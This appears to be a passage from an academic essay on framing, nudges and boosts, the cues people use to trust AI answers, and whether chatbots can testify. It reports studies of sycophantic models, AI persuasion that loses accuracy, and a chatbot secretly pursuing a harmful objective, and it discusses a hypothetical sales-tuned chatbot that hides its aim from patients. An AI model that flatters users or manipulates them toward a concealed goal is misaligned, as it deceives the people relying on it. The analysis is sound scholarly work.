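Speakers also reveal information when they choose between two descriptions of the same fact. In 2003, Craig McKenzie and Jonathan Nelson showed people a cup with liquid at the halfway mark. People were more likely to call it "half empty" if it had started full, and listeners who heard "half empty" were more likely to guess that it had started full. Sher and McKenzie (2006), in *Information Leakage from Logically Equivalent Frames*, argue that two frames are equivalent in the way that matters only if a listener can learn nothing relevant from the speaker's choice between them. "Half empty" and "half full" don't meet this condition. Sher and McKenzie also found that speakers were more likely to mention a research team's failure rate, rather than its success rate, when the team was obviously inept. Speakers can therefore convey an opinion through their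 choice of frame, as Gigerenzer suggested about the surgeon who mentions survival.

Listeners might make these inferences and still be swayed by something else, such as the pleasant sound of "survive". To find out, Leong, McKenzie and colleagues (2017), in *The Role of Inference in Attribute Framing Effects*, separated the inference from the wording. They asked 414 students to imagine recruiting a high school basketball player, and divided them into three groups:

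1. Some students read either that the player "made 40%" of his shots or that he "missed 60%", and rated his value from 0 to 10. The average ratings were 4.93 and 3.42, an ordinary framing effect.
2. Others read one of the same descriptions but estimated how well a typical player shoots. Those who read "made" guessed that typical players make 42% of their shots, and those who read "missed" guessed 49%.
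3. The remaining students each received one of these guesses along with a neutral description, that the player made 40% and missed 60%. They rated him 5.50 if the guess came from someone who had read "made" and 4.46 if it came from someone who had read "missed".

The students in the third group all read the same wording, yet their ratings differed by about two thirds as much as the first group's. So the inference alone is enough to produce a framing effect, although the wording may add to it.

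If people use a frame to fill a gap in their knowledge, those who know more should need it less. In a second experiment with 364 participants, people who got every answer wrong on a basketball quiz rated a player about 2.3 points higher when they read "made" than when they read "missed". The predicted difference for people with perfect scores was about 0.6 points. A frame about a medical treatment moved basketball experts and novices equally. The result is somewhat fragile, because only the women showed this pattern. The men showed no framing effect in the basketball case, whatever their score.

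A listener should also stop trusting a frame when the speaker wants to mislead. Leong and McKenzie (2018), in *Friend or Foe?*, tested this with 73 pairs of students. One student in each pair chose how to describe something, and the other guessed the reference point behind the description. For 16 rounds both scored when the guess was right. Then the rules changed so that the first student scored only when the guess was wrong. The first students stopped choosing informative frames, and their partners stopped drawing conclusions from the frames. Altmann, Falk and Grunewald found a similar change in people who set defaults. These people picked the best default 98% of the time when their interests matched those of the people choosing, but only 56% of the time, close to chance, when interests conflicted.

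So people do revise their inferences from a frame when they meet a defeater, at least when the rules of a game announce the conflict. This doesn't show that the frame loses all its influence, since Leong and McKenzie measured guesses about the speaker, and a listener who distrusts the word "missed" may still like the player less. The patient with the chatbot is also worse off than these students, because nobody has told the patient that the chatbot is tuned for sales.

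Understanding a frame well can even make someone easier to mislead. *How syntax promotes stereotypes* (Holmes, Wu and colleagues, 2026) reports experiments with 1,593 people on sentences such as "Girls are just as good as boys at math", which seem to treat boys as the standard. In the first experiment, participants read a report containing such sentences, said which sex was naturally better at math, and then copied out the part of the report that had influenced them most. Among those who didn't copy out the comparison, 77% chose boys after reading that girls were as good as boys, but only 35% did after reading that boys were as good as girls. Among those who did copy it out, the figures were 51% and 29%.

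Participants also took a separate test of whether they could tell what a writer's word order implied. Those who scored higher were more likely to accept the implied message, which is hard to reconcile with the idea that frames work by bypassing people's understanding. Some participants apparently noticed the message and rejected it, but they seem to have been resisting the stereotype about gender and math rather than frames in general. When the comparison was between girls and boys, participants who pointed to it were less affected by it. That difference disappeared when the researchers used groups with no reputation for math ability, such as Montanans and Wyomingites.

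### What happens when people are told

The philosopher Luc Bovens wrote that defaults "typically work best in the dark". If he is right, telling people about a default should weaken it. Loewenstein, Bryce and colleagues (2015), in *Warning*, tested this with hypothetical advance directives, forms on which people say what treatment they want if they become too ill to decide. The participants were Carnegie Mellon alumni and New York Times readers (the paper gives their number as both 758 and 1,027). Some received a form with the answers favoring comfort already selected, and others a form with the answers favoring longer life selected. The researchers told half of them about the default before they filled in the form and half afterward. They also told everyone that other participants had received the opposite default, so neither default could easily pass for the researchers' advice. Everyone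 then filled in a second form with nothing selected.

The table shows how often participants chose comfort, averaged over five treatments such as dialysis and feeding tubes.

| When participants learned of the default | Comfort default | Longer-life default | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| After choosing | 46.9% | 30.2% | 16.7 points |
| Before choosing | 50.7% | 41.2% | 9.5 points |
| After choosing, on the second form | 47.3% | 36.3% | 11.0 points |

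The warning seems to have removed about two fifths of the effect. If we measure bypassing by the effect that remains after such a warning, more than half of this default's influence bypassed people's reason. But participants who wanted to change an answer had to tick another box and write their initials, so some of the remaining effect may have come from a wish to save trouble. The second form largely removed that motive, since everyone had to answer again, but people who have just thought about a question may sensibly stick with their answer. The default also had no effect on the general question of whether to prefer comfort or a longer life, where more than three quarters chose comfort under every condition. It mattered only for the specific treatments, about which participants were presumably less sure.

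Steffel, Williams and Pogacar (2016), in *Ethically Deployed Defaults*, found that disclosure made no detectable difference to a default's strength. In one experiment, they offered free hot chocolate at a university. Without disclosure, 100% of people took whipped cream when it came by default, and 6% did when they had to ask for it. When a sign explained the default and its intended effect, the figures were 90% and 2%.

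In another experiment, 817 people imagined renting an apartment with optional energy-saving features that added to the rent. The landlord said he wanted tenants to choose them, either to help the environment or to get himself a tax break. People kept about 11 features when the rent already included them and chose between 5 and 6 when it didn't. The difference was about the same whether he explained the purpose of the default before or after they chose, and whichever motive he gave. This is a problem for Levy, because advice from someone with a selfish motive should count for less. People did choose about one feature fewer on average when the landlord wanted a tax break, but they did this whether or not the features were the default. Their suspicion seems to have made the features less appealing without weakening the effect of the default.

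Steffel and colleagues think that people begin by looking for reasons to keep the default, and that a warning doesn't tell them how to correct for this. Asking people to say why they would prefer one option or the other did weaken the default's effect. If this explanation is right, people reason about a default, but one-sidedly, so "bypass" is a poor description.

Other experiments found that disclosure did not significantly weaken defaults and sometimes strengthened them. In *Can nudges be transparent and yet effective?*, Bruns, Kantorowicz-Reznichenko and colleagues (2018) used a default to raise contributions to climate protection, and telling people about its likely influence, its purpose or both made no significant difference. *Transparency effects on policy compliance* reports three experiments in which fewer people opted out when the person endorsing the default was open about it.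 In *Nudging* (2023), an experiment with 623 participants, disclosure also led more people to keep the default, but only among those who took longer to decide. Disclosure made these slower deciders easier to steer, perhaps because they concluded that an open adviser deserved some trust.

Levy can accept all three results, since disclosure of this kind only confirms that somebody recommends the default. Arroyos-Calvera, Lohse and McDonald (2024), in *Beyond social influence*, ran a better test, though with explicit recommendations instead of defaults. In two online experiments, 1,280 people made choices about dividing money and taking risks. Some received recommendations based on earlier participants' choices, while others received recommendations they knew a computer had picked at random. The random recommendations influenced choices about as much.

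That result is surprising if people follow recommendations for the information they contain. A follow-up with 481 participants found some signs that people used a recommendation as a starting point or an excuse, or felt they ought to follow it. However, these choices had no correct answer. Someone who can't decide between two lotteries loses nothing by letting a random suggestion settle it, as they might toss a coin. The same person might well ignore a random suggestion about which medicine to take.

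The evidence on defaults therefore gives Levy and Grundmann each only partial support. People do read defaults as advice, but a default can keep much of its effect after people learn that it isn't advice. Some of the remaining effect may come from sensible reasons, such as saving effort, so an influence that persists after a warning hasn't necessarily bypassed anyone's reason.

### How large the effects are

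Researchers also disagree about how much nudges matter. *The effectiveness of nudging* (Mertens and colleagues, 2022) pooled more than 200 studies and found an average effect of d = 0.43. But journals tend to publish studies that find an effect, which can make nudges look stronger than they are. *No evidence for nudging after adjusting for publication bias* (Maier and colleagues, 2022) corrected the same data for this, and the average fell to 0.04. Such corrections depend on assumptions about which studies are missing. Maier and colleagues also noted that results varied widely, so some nudges may work even if the average effect is close to zero.

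In *RCTs to Scale*, DellaVigna and Linos (2022) analyzed all the trials, published or not, run by two large US nudge units, which test nudges for government agencies. The 126 trials involved 23 million people. On average, a nudge raised the share of people who did what the agency wanted by 1.4 percentage points, compared with 8.7 points in trials from academic journals. DellaVigna and Linos attribute much of the gap to the selective publication of small studies.

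Schmidt and Engelen (2020), in *The ethics of nudging*, find small effects reassuring in one respect, since a nudge that most people ignore must be fairly easy to resist. Their example is a cafeteria that would be pleased to sell 10% more apples. But an average effect doesn't show how easily each person resisted. Many customers would never have bought an apple, or would have bought one anyway, and the nudge may have been hard to resist for the few whose choice it changed. The average also combines reminders, labels and defaults, which may work in different ways, so a small average gives little reason to doubt the hot chocolate experiment, where the default determined what nearly everyone drank.

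### Teaching people better shortcuts

Critics of nudging often say they would rather learn to choose well than have someone arrange their choices. Schmidt and Engelen quote the legal philosopher Jeremy Waldron, who wishes he "could be made a better chooser". Ralph Hertwig and Till Grüne-Yanoff call interventions with this aim "boosts". Unlike a nudge, a boost improves a person's skill at deciding, which the person can then use or not.

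Their approach includes teaching people to express risks as natural frequencies, which are counts of people. Suppose that 1% of patients have a disease, that a test detects 90% of cases, and that it also gives a false alarm to 9% of healthy patients. A patient tests positive and wants to know how likely it is that they have the disease. With percentages, the calculation is:

(0.01 × 0.90) / (0.01 × 0.90 + 0.99 × 0.09) ≈ 0.09

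Most people can't do this in their heads, and many would guess close to 90%. But the patient can imagine 1,000 people taking the test. Ten have the disease, and nine of them test positive. Of the 990 who are healthy, about 89 also test positive. So only nine of the 98 people who test positive are ill, which is again about 9%.

A doctor who presents the counts helps with this one decision, but a patient who learns to turn percentages into counts can also do it for later tests when the doctor gives percentages. Peter Sedlmeier and Gigerenzer tested such training in *Teaching Bayesian Reasoning in Less Than Two Hours* (2001). They taught some people to construct frequencies and others to put probabilities into the formula. Both groups could apply what they had learned to new problems, but those who learned to use frequencies did better immediately after the training and kept the skill for longer.

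Other boosts wear off. *Psychological booster shots targeting memory increase long-term resistance against misinformation* (Maertens et al., 2025) reports five experiments with 11,759 participants on "inoculation", which teaches people to recognize misleading techniques by showing them harmless examples. Text and video versions could still work a month later, while the effects of games seemed to fade faster. Reminders helped people retain what they had learned. A boost may therefore need repeating, though a person who forgets a skill has still had the chance to use it.

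Boosts don't generally replace shortcuts with long deliberation. "Imagine 1,000 people" is itself a simple rule that works by sparing the patient most of the arithmetic. The rule for heart attack patients, which uses at most three questions, is another shortcut that a hospital could teach its doctors. With practice, they might apply it almost without thinking, and their judgments would still be their own.

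A pharmacist might similarly teach a patient always to check that the study a chatbot cites exists before acting on its advice about a drug. The patient wouldn't need to understand the study, and following the rule would have exposed the sales-tuned chatbot. But the chatbot's developers could teach an equally simple rule, that an answer with a citation is safe to trust. Patients could learn to follow either rule quickly and automatically, so the speed of their thinking can't explain why the pharmacist's influence is respectful and the developers' is manipulative.

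## The cues people use to judge AI answers

Most users probably don't look up the studies a chatbot cites. They judge an answer largely by how it reads, using habits they learned from listening to people. Researchers have tested several of these habits with language models, often by changing one feature of an answer and measuring the effect on people's trust.

A cue can help users decide whether to trust a source, or which of its answers to trust. Suppose a chatbot is right 95% of the time and sounds confident every time. Someone who believes its confident answers will be right 95% of the time, so confidence has a high cue validity. But confidence doesn't help them find the 5% of answers that are wrong. As models improve, following cues like this one becomes safer, even if the cues get no better at identifying mistakes.

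### Fluency

A person who clearly explains how two drugs interact has usually learned something about drugs, because someone who hasn't would struggle to find the words. Language models write fluently about almost anything, and Palod, Biswas and Kambhampati (2026) point out in *Evaluating the False Trust Engendered by LLM Explanations* that a model's false answers often have the same tone and fluency as its correct ones. A sensible user would therefore skip fluency, as in take-the-best, and look for another cue.

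Lack, Tikhomirov and colleagues (2026) argue in *When Reasoning looks like Hidden Understanding* that people mistake the form of language for evidence of understanding. *Beyond Explainable AI (XAI)* (2026) describes a neuroradiology study in which GPT-4's detailed, fluent explanations led people to defer to it even when its recommendations were wrong. We can't tell whether the detail or the fluency was responsible. If nearly all AI answers are fluent, fluency does little to help people tell right answers from wrong ones, but it is less clear how much fluency alone sways users.

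### Length and detail

A long explanation takes a person effort and gives listeners more chances to catch a mistake, so someone who doesn't know the subject has reason to keep it short. But a model can produce several paragraphs on any subject in seconds.

In *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know*, Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues (2024) tested how much length affects people's judgments of AI answers. Across their experiments, 301 people in the United States read answers from GPT-3.5, PaLM 2 or GPT-4o and estimated the probability that each was correct. In one set of experiments, the researchers varied the length of the explanation. Long explanations typically had 64 to 115 words, and short ones had 24 to 34. The shortest replies, of about nine words, gave only the answer and the model's confidence level.

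Participants were more confident in answers that came with longer explanations, but they got no better at telling right answers from wrong ones. The researchers measured this skill as the chance that a participant would be more confident in a randomly chosen correct answer than in a randomly chosen wrong one, which would be 0.5 for someone guessing. The averages were essentially the same, at 0.54 for long explanations and 0.57 for the briefest replies.

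The researchers set the length themselves, so their experiment doesn't show whether models naturally write more when they are right. There is a little evidence that they do. Ibrahim, Hafner and Rocher (2025) found in *Training language models to be warm and empathetic makes them less reliable* that each extra 100 characters in an answer was associated with an error rate 0.32 percentage points lower. At that rate, an answer 500 characters longer would be about 1.6 points less likely to be wrong. Length is therefore a very weak sign of accuracy in these models, and people seem to give it too much weight. The models in both studies are now fairly old, so newer ones may differ.

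### Expressed confidence

A doctor who says "I'm certain" and turns out to be wrong loses some of the patient's trust, so careful doctors save such words for what they know. Listeners can still rely too much on confidence. Lack and colleagues cite research that found people tend to rely on a witness's confidence even when the testimony contains contradictions.

Users also give a lot of weight to a model's stated confidence. Steyvers and colleagues found that people were most confident in answers that began "I am sure", less confident in those that began "I am somewhat sure", and much less confident still in those that began "I am not sure". This would be reasonable if the words matched the model's chances of being right, but the models' default explanations conveyed little of the confidence that the researchers could measure inside the models. The probability a model assigned to its own answer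 scored between 0.75 and 0.78 at separating right answers from wrong ones, while people who read the default explanations scored only about 0.6.

The researchers then looked only at cases where the wording happened to match the model's internal confidence. In these cases, people were better at judging which answers were right. But their final answers to the multiple-choice questions didn't improve, perhaps because knowing that an answer is doubtful doesn't help someone find a better one.

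Some models can produce hedges that help users judge their answers. *Don't Pick a Winner* (2026) reports on a system that labels what the underlying model believes with phrases such as "as far as I know". With one model, Qwen, these statements were right 79.9% of the time when they came with words like "confident", 41.7% with words like "I believe", and 28.3% with words like "not sure". But 67% of the answers had no such wording, and 58.7% of those were right.

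Hedging a correct answer can lead people to reject it. *Referential Uncertainty in Human–AI Collaboration* (2026) describes an experiment in which people decided whether to accept an AI partner's answers. When the researchers hedged all the wrong answers and no others, acceptance of wrong answers fell from 59% to 34%, while acceptance of correct ones hardly changed. In a more realistic condition, only 69% of the hedges fell on wrong answers, and acceptance of the mistakenly hedged correct answers fell from 87% to 49%.

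A confident tone can also affect how carefully people read. Park, Deng and colleagues (2025), in *Critical or Compliant?*, showed each of 800 people an AI-generated moral judgment and the reasoning behind it, written in a hedged, neutral or confident tone. The confident tone lowered the odds of people reporting an error in the reasoning by about two fifths compared with the neutral one, but made no measurable difference to how much they said they trusted the system. Asking people whether they trust a system could therefore miss this effect.

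Confidence is the easiest of these cues to make reliable, because developers can measure how often a model is right when its answers sound certain. It is unclear whether the ordinary wording of the latest chatbots is already a good guide to how likely an answer is to be right, and this may well vary between chatbots.

### Facts and citations

Someone who can give many specific facts about a subject has usually studied it, and each one they get wrong gives a listener a chance to notice. AI models can supply facts much faster than a listener can check them.

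In *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI*, Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues (2025) tested how well 19 AI models could change people's minds on political issues, with 76,977 participants in the UK. Models told to concentrate on facts and evidence moved opinions by 10.6 points on a 100-point scale, compared with 8.3 for models told only to be as persuasive as possible. Each additional factual claim was associated with about 0.3 points more persuasion.

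The researchers also checked 466,769 of the claims and rated 81% as accurate. But accuracy tended to fall as models became more persuasive. When the March 2025 version of GPT-4o was told to use facts, 62% of its claims were accurate, compared with 78% under other instructions. False claims didn't seem to be more persuasive in themselves. When the researchers told another model to make up information, it made slightly more false claims and persuaded people no better. People apparently responded to the number of claims and did little to filter out the false ones.

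The pattern also appeared with newer models, including Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4. In *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026) analyzed 18,978 conversations in which AI systems or people tried to persuade someone. Across 13 groups of persuaders, the average number of claims accounted for 89% of the variation in how persuasive they were, compared with 75% for the number of accurate claims. The share of a persuader's claims that were false had almost no correlation (0.05) with whether the listener thought the persuader had lied or made things up.

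Sounding more confident didn't give the AI systems their advantage. They used fewer words of emphasis than the human persuaders, though they also used fewer hedges. When the researchers limited an AI to roughly the length and speed of a debater's messages, it made about 12 claims per conversation instead of 37 and lost its advantage over the best human group.

We still can't conclude that people were using "many facts" as a shortcut. Hackenburg and colleagues mention this possibility, but a longer list may also persuade because it is more likely to include an argument the listener finds convincing. A model also has less reason to pile up claims when answering an ordinary question than when trying to persuade. Some of the 2026 models were more accurate than the human persuaders and others were far less accurate, so the number of facts in an answer is a poor guide to its accuracy unless the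 user knows something about the model.

Citations should be a better cue because a reader can open them, but models often refer to an authority without giving the reader anything to open. *Signals, Evidence, and Context* (Biswas and Lin, 2026) studied 489,283 pairs of chatbot answers and user replies from real conversations. Among answers that made a checkable claim and got a relevant reply, 31.9% appealed to research, experts or some other authority, but only 1.33% contained a written-out web address. The saved conversations may be missing some links that users saw, but the gap is very large.

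It isn't clear that mentioning research makes users less careful. After answers that mentioned an authority, users were generally more likely to ask for support and to dispute the answer. This may be because models mention authorities more often on disputed questions. The records also don't show whether anyone clicked on a link.

Few people seem to check the sources behind AI answers. Lack and colleagues cite a finding that fewer than 1% of people who see one of Google's AI summaries click through to its sources, and a study suggesting that even random citations can raise trust. Making evidence easier to inspect may not change what people do with an answer. *PaperTrail* (2026) describes an interface that shows the evidence for each claim in an answer about academic papers. The 26 people who tried it trusted the model less than they did with an ordinary interface, but didn't rely on the model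 significantly less.

A citation that exists and supports the claim is good evidence, much stronger than a mere mention of "research", which a model can add effortlessly.

### Displayed reasoning

When a colleague shows their working, others can check it, and a person who doesn't understand a problem will usually make a visible mistake. Many chatbots now display a "chain of thought", the text a model generates before its answer, or a summary of it. This text doesn't always reflect how the model reached the answer, so a sensible-looking explanation may have had little to do with the result.

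Lack and colleagues offer a theory of why displayed reasoning affects people, though they didn't test it. In their view, phrases such as "upon reconsidering the evidence" make a system appear to think, so people can imagine deferring to it. But people often ignore others who think, so they defer to the system when they also believe it is a superior source of knowledge. Lack and colleagues suggest that chatbots seem superior because they combine machines' reputation for objectivity with an apparently human understanding. They cite a study in which some participants saw an AI explanation that contradicted known medical facts and concluded that "the model must know something I don't".

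Palod and colleagues tested displayed reasoning on 125 high school graduates. Each participant judged eight answers to difficult science and mathematics problems, half of them wrong, and earned 25 cents for each correct judgment. The problems were too hard for most participants to solve themselves. Each of the five groups of 25 saw the answers in a different form. The last column of the table is calculated from their reported accuracy figures.

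| What participants saw with the problem | Correct answers they accepted | Wrong answers they accepted |
|---|---|---|
| Answer only | 61% | 53% |
| Answer and full reasoning | 76% | 55% |
| Answer and summary of the reasoning | 65% | 52% |
| Answer and an argument for it | 75% | 58% |
| Answer and arguments for and against it | 68% | 47% |

Palod and colleagues conclude that displayed reasoning is "persuasive but not informative", but their figures seem more favorable than that. Seeing the full reasoning raised acceptance of correct answers by 15 points and of wrong answers by only 2, so it apparently helped people recognize good answers but not reject bad ones. Seeing arguments on both sides helped more with rejecting bad answers, though with groups this small, a six-point difference could easily be chance. The summary, which is closer to what most commercial chatbots display, made little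 difference either way.

An AI's reasoning may be more useful when people can follow it. Lim, Shin and Hong (2026), in *Do Reasoning Representations Help Humans Evaluate LLM Outputs?*, had 50 people look for errors planted in some of GPT-5's reasoning. With plain step-by-step reasoning, participants found the faulty step 95.5% of the time and wrongly reported errors in only 7.7% of the correct examples. The format they liked most, in which the model first set out a plan, helped them much less. With that format, they found 57.1% of the planted errors and wrongly reported errors in 19.2% of the correct examples.

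Whether people notice a mistake in the reasoning also depends on the kind of mistake. In the experiment by Park and colleagues, people reported an error 69% of the time when the reasoning contradicted itself, 66% when it included invented details, and only 39% when it left out an important step or fact. Even when there was no error, 16% thought they had found one. Omissions were also the most common error in model reasoning that the researchers had not altered. Displayed reasoning would therefore give Bob little protection against Anna's true but selective reasons.

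The results on displayed reasoning are mixed. It can help people who understand the subject well enough to check the steps, but its presence in a chatbot's response is only weak evidence of whether the answer is right.

### Warmth and agreement

Among people, warmth is mainly a cue to benevolence, not competence. Agreement can be a cue to truth, since two people who independently reach the same conclusion are more likely to be right than one. But the second person's agreement is weak evidence if they would have agreed with whatever the first person said.

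People also seem to treat warmth as a slight sign of competence. *Anthropomorphism and Trust in Human-Large Language Model interactions* (2026) reports an experiment in which raising a model's warmth from minimal to medium increased ratings of its competence by about 0.4 points. Raising the competence it displayed by the same step increased those ratings by about 2.5 points, so people didn't simply confuse warmth with competence.

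Agreement with the user may be a more persuasive cue. *Verbal tics in frontier language models* (2026), a review of research on how models write, describes a study by Cheng and colleagues of 11 models and 2,405 people. On average, the models approved of users' actions 49% more often than other people did. This approval changed participants' views of who was responsible and their intentions to put things right, yet they preferred the models that gave it.

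Ibrahim and colleagues tested whether warm models are less accurate by training five models on 1,617 conversations in which they had made the chatbot's answers warmer while trying to keep the content the same. The models' error rates rose by 7.4 percentage points on average. When users stated a false belief, such as that London is the capital of France, the warm models' error rate was 11 percentage points higher than the originals'. To check whether training in general caused the errors, the researchers also trained two of the original models on cold versions of the same conversations. The cold models did about as well as the originals, and sometimes better.

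*Empathy Is Not the Scapegoat for Declines in Factuality and Reliability* (Shi, Mehreen and colleagues, 2026) disputes this explanation. The researchers trained three models on a larger collection of conversations without changing the tone, and the models got worse by about as much as they did with warm answers. One model's score on a truthfulness test fell from 0.74 to 0.65 in both cases. The researchers blame the mismatch between long chats and the short factual questions in the tests.

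This explanation doesn't obviously account for the cold models, which learned from the same kind of chats. Perhaps cold, direct answers are closer to what the tests require. Shi and colleagues also trained models on data that matched the tests better, which removed much of the damage. But even then, warm training lowered all three models' scores by between 0.09 and 0.23 on a test of whether they stick to their stated beliefs under pressure. So warmth itself may do some harm, at least to honesty.

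If Shi and colleagues are right, a neutral-sounding model with similar training could be just as unreliable as a warm one, and a model's warmth would not indicate whether its answers were more or less accurate. Whether they are right is still an open question. The case against relying on agreement is stronger, and a user who states an opinion and then asks a chatbot whether it is correct should give little weight to a yes.

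### Trusting too little

People also reject good answers. In Palod and colleagues' experiment, participants who saw only an answer rejected about 39% of the correct ones. Mistaken hedges and elaborate reasoning can make people reject more. A patient who distrusts a correct warning about a drug may come to as much harm as one who trusts an invented reassurance.

People who say they distrust AI may still follow its advice. *Do We Know What They Know We Know?* (2026) describes students who called AI systems shallow, weak at mathematics and prone to making things up, but relied on them anyway. They trusted human experts more but relied on them less, partly for social reasons.

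### How a cue comes to mislead

A cue can lose its connection with accuracy in at least three ways, which have different implications for whether anyone is manipulating the user.

An AI model's fluency can win users' trust without anyone intending it to. A model trained on human writing learns how knowledgeable people sound, because much of the writing on a subject such as medicine comes from people who know something about it. The model can then write in the same manner where it has no accurate information. A user who trusts a fluent mistake has been unlucky, though developers who know about the problem and do nothing may still be careless.

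Training can also reward the cue, because developers often train models on people's ratings of their answers. *Verbal tics* reports that answers matching a user's stated view often get higher ratings, and that training for high ratings can make answers less truthful. If raters also like answers they feel sure about, the same process could favor unnecessary length. The 2025 experiments by Hackenburg and colleagues show how such a reward can work, although they rewarded persuasion instead of approval. Their system generated at least 12 possible replies at each turn and sent the one it predicted would change the person's mind the most. With open models, this increased persuasion by 2.3 points and lowered the share of accurate claims by 2.2 points, even though nobody had asked for false claims.

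Finally, whoever deploys a model can instruct it to use the cue. The instruction needn't be dishonest. Hackenburg and colleagues prompted for high-quality facts, and accuracy still fell. The clearest case of exploiting a heuristic is when a deployer gives a model an aim hidden from users, as the developers of the sales-tuned chatbot did.

*DISARM-ing the Hidden Puppetmaster* tested an interface that points out a chatbot's manipulative tactics and hidden incentives during a conversation. In the experiment, 488 people asked for advice from a chatbot that was secretly pursuing a harmful objective. The beliefs of people who used the interface moved 78% less toward the chatbot's objective than the beliefs of people who didn't. People who used the interface also judged the chatbot less reliable and its advice more biased.

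In an earlier trial with 12 people, the chatbot was so pushy that participants often recognized on their own what it was doing, so the researchers made it subtler. A patient who reads a calm, well-written answer with a citation gets no such warning. The interface could help that patient only if it detected a sales motive that didn't show in the answer.

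## Whether AI systems can testify

People judge AI answers using habits they learned from listening to other people, but a chatbot may not be a speaker. Suppose a traveler asks one when the last train home leaves, and it answers that the train leaves at 22:40. If this is testimony, non-reductionists can say that the traveler may believe it unless something counts against it. If it is more like the reading on a gauge, the traveler presumably needs evidence that the chatbot is reliable about trains. The question matters less to reductionists, because they ask for such evidence about human speakers too.

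Whether AI systems can testify also matters when what they say is false. Suppose a chatbot gives a traveler the wrong time for the last train, which left at 22:10, and the traveler spends the night on a bench. A ticket clerk who made the same mistake would owe the traveler an apology, but it is less obvious who owes one when the mistake came from a chatbot.

### Giving one's word

Wet umbrellas in a hallway are evidence that it is raining, but the people who left them there aren't vouching for it. In *Getting Told and Being Believed*, Richard Moran (2005) argues that telling someone it is raining gives them a different kind of reason to believe it. The speaker freely takes responsibility for the truth of the statement, and the hearer believes the speaker, not just the statement. Philosophers call this the assurance view. If a friend doubts the traveler's belief about the train, the traveler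 can reply that the clerk said so, and the friend can take it up with the clerk. The assurance may still be a bad reason, for example if the clerk has never looked at the timetable.

A chatbot can print the words "I guarantee it", but it won't pay for the traveler's taxi if the time it gave is wrong. On the assurance view, it therefore gives the traveler no assurance, so the traveler has to rely on ordinary evidence, such as the chatbot's past accuracy. If the answer is false, the traveler can complain only to the people responsible for the chatbot.

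Freiman (2024) finds in *AI-Testimony, Conversational AIs, and Our Anthropocentric Theory of Testimony* that philosophers usually require a testifier to intend to testify, to be open to criticism as a rational and responsible agent, and to be something people can trust. Elizabeth Fricker accordingly calls automated train announcements "fake testimony". But she thinks passengers who discover that a machine is speaking keep their grounds for believing the announcement.

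Sylvia Plath's diaries, published after her death, make the requirement of intention harder to defend. Readers learn things from them, although she didn't write them to inform anyone. Jennifer Lackey therefore allows that people can testify without meaning to, if others reasonably take their act of communication to convey the information. Chatbots would seem to meet this condition, but Lackey also requires a testifier to be a person.

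The claim that nobody can trust a machine goes back to Annette Baier's distinction between trusting and merely relying. Nguyen, in *Trust as an Unquestioning Attitude*, illustrates it with a teacher who notices that a colleague walks past every day at five to twelve and starts using this as a signal to leave for class. If the colleague doesn't appear one day, the teacher may be disappointed but has no grounds for complaint. If the colleague had promised to knock, the teacher could feel betrayed. Baier thinks people can rely on objects but not trust them, because objects can't betray them.

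Nguyen disagrees. Climbers talk of trusting a rope, and people who have been through an earthquake say they no longer trust the ground. They must still rely on the ground, so the trust they lost must be more than reliance. Nguyen thinks it is an unquestioning attitude, meaning a settled disposition to depend on something without asking whether it will hold. People need this attitude because they can't keep checking everything. When something they trust in this way fails, they may feel betrayed, much as they do when their own memory fails, because they had made it part of how they think and act. Coliva (2025), in *Hinge trust*, likewise describes a basic form of trust that extends to objects and surroundings.

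Nguyen accepts that one kind of trust can be placed only in people and other agents. But on Nguyen's account, a traveler who has used a chatbot for months and no longer checks its train times does trust it, even though it can't make promises. That trust explains why the traveler turns up at 22:35 without questioning the time. It doesn't justify the belief, since people can also stop questioning an unreliable source, and it doesn't settle who is to blame when the traveler is stranded.

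### Reading an instrument

Someone who reads the time off a station clock relies on an instrument. *Taking It Not at Face Value* (Iizuka 2024) discusses Ernest Sosa's account of when this justifies a belief. The clock must be reliable, and the person needs some basis for assuming so, such as having seen it give the right time before or having heard from others that it does. The traveler could meet the second condition by comparing the chatbot's answers with the departure board a few times.

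Goldberg, in *Epistemic extendedness, testimony, and the epistemology of instrument-based belief*, defends a sharp division between instruments and speakers. He thinks the process of forming a belief from testimony extends into the speaker, so anyone judging the belief has to consider how the speaker arrived at it. He denies that the process extends into a clock when someone relies on it for the time. According to Freiman, part of his reason is that only a speaker can be irrational or irresponsible. When a computer gives false information, Goldberg says, we blame the programmer or our own use of the program. On this view, the stranded traveler should blame whoever built or ran the chatbot, or perhaps regret not looking at the board.

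Goldberg's division could help a defender of the bypassing test deal with lies. If the speaker's thinking is part of the process that produces the hearer's belief, a liar damages that process even when the hearer reasons well. But if the sales-tuned chatbot is an instrument, its workings are part of the patient's surroundings, and the defender can't say that they damage the process that produces the patient's belief.

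Chatbots are unusual instruments, however, because their output is language. A driver has to work out what the position of a fuel gauge's needle means, whereas a traveler who asks a chatbot about a train simply believes the answer. Iizuka reports Freiman's worry that theories of instruments cover mechanisms and readings but leave out the content that people take from language. This doesn't seem decisive, because a departure board also displays words and people readily treat it as an instrument. The range of a chatbot's answers may matter more. A fuel gauge measures one thing, so a few checks reveal a good deal about its reliability, but a chatbot's good record on trains is little evidence about its answers on drugs.

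### A category in between

Freiman thinks chatbots fit neither category and proposes a new one, "AI-testimony", with three conditions:

1. The output states something, or people can infer a statement from it.
2. An AI system generated the statement and software delivered it, with no other person directly involved.
3. The person perceives it much as they would perceive testimony from a human. This is a matter of degree, since a talking robot is more like a human speaker than a text message is.

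The chatbot's answer of "22:40" meets these conditions. A recording of a clerk reading out the timetable doesn't, because no AI system generated it. Nor does a phone reading a brother's text message aloud, since that is the brother's testimony. Freiman assigns responsibility for false answers to the people and institutions behind the technology. Because many people contributed to it, identifying those responsible can be hard, and Freiman leaves open how to divide the blame.

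The new category doesn't explain what justifies the traveler's belief. Under Freiman's definition, a person gains knowledge through AI-testimony if the three conditions hold and the statement is true. A chatbot that made up "22:40" and happened to be right would apparently give the traveler knowledge, so the definition needs a reliability requirement.

Bell (2026), in *The Turk Is Mechanical, and Yet He Plays*, objects more broadly that naming a category doesn't settle when to believe what falls under it. Bell also thinks Freiman may have drawn the boundary in the wrong place. Suppose a student generates several essays on the fall of the Soviet Union with language models and hands one in. The professor spots the fraud but still learns something about Soviet media from the essay. This looks like an interesting case of AI-testimony, yet Freiman's definition may exclude it because the student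 chose which essay to submit.

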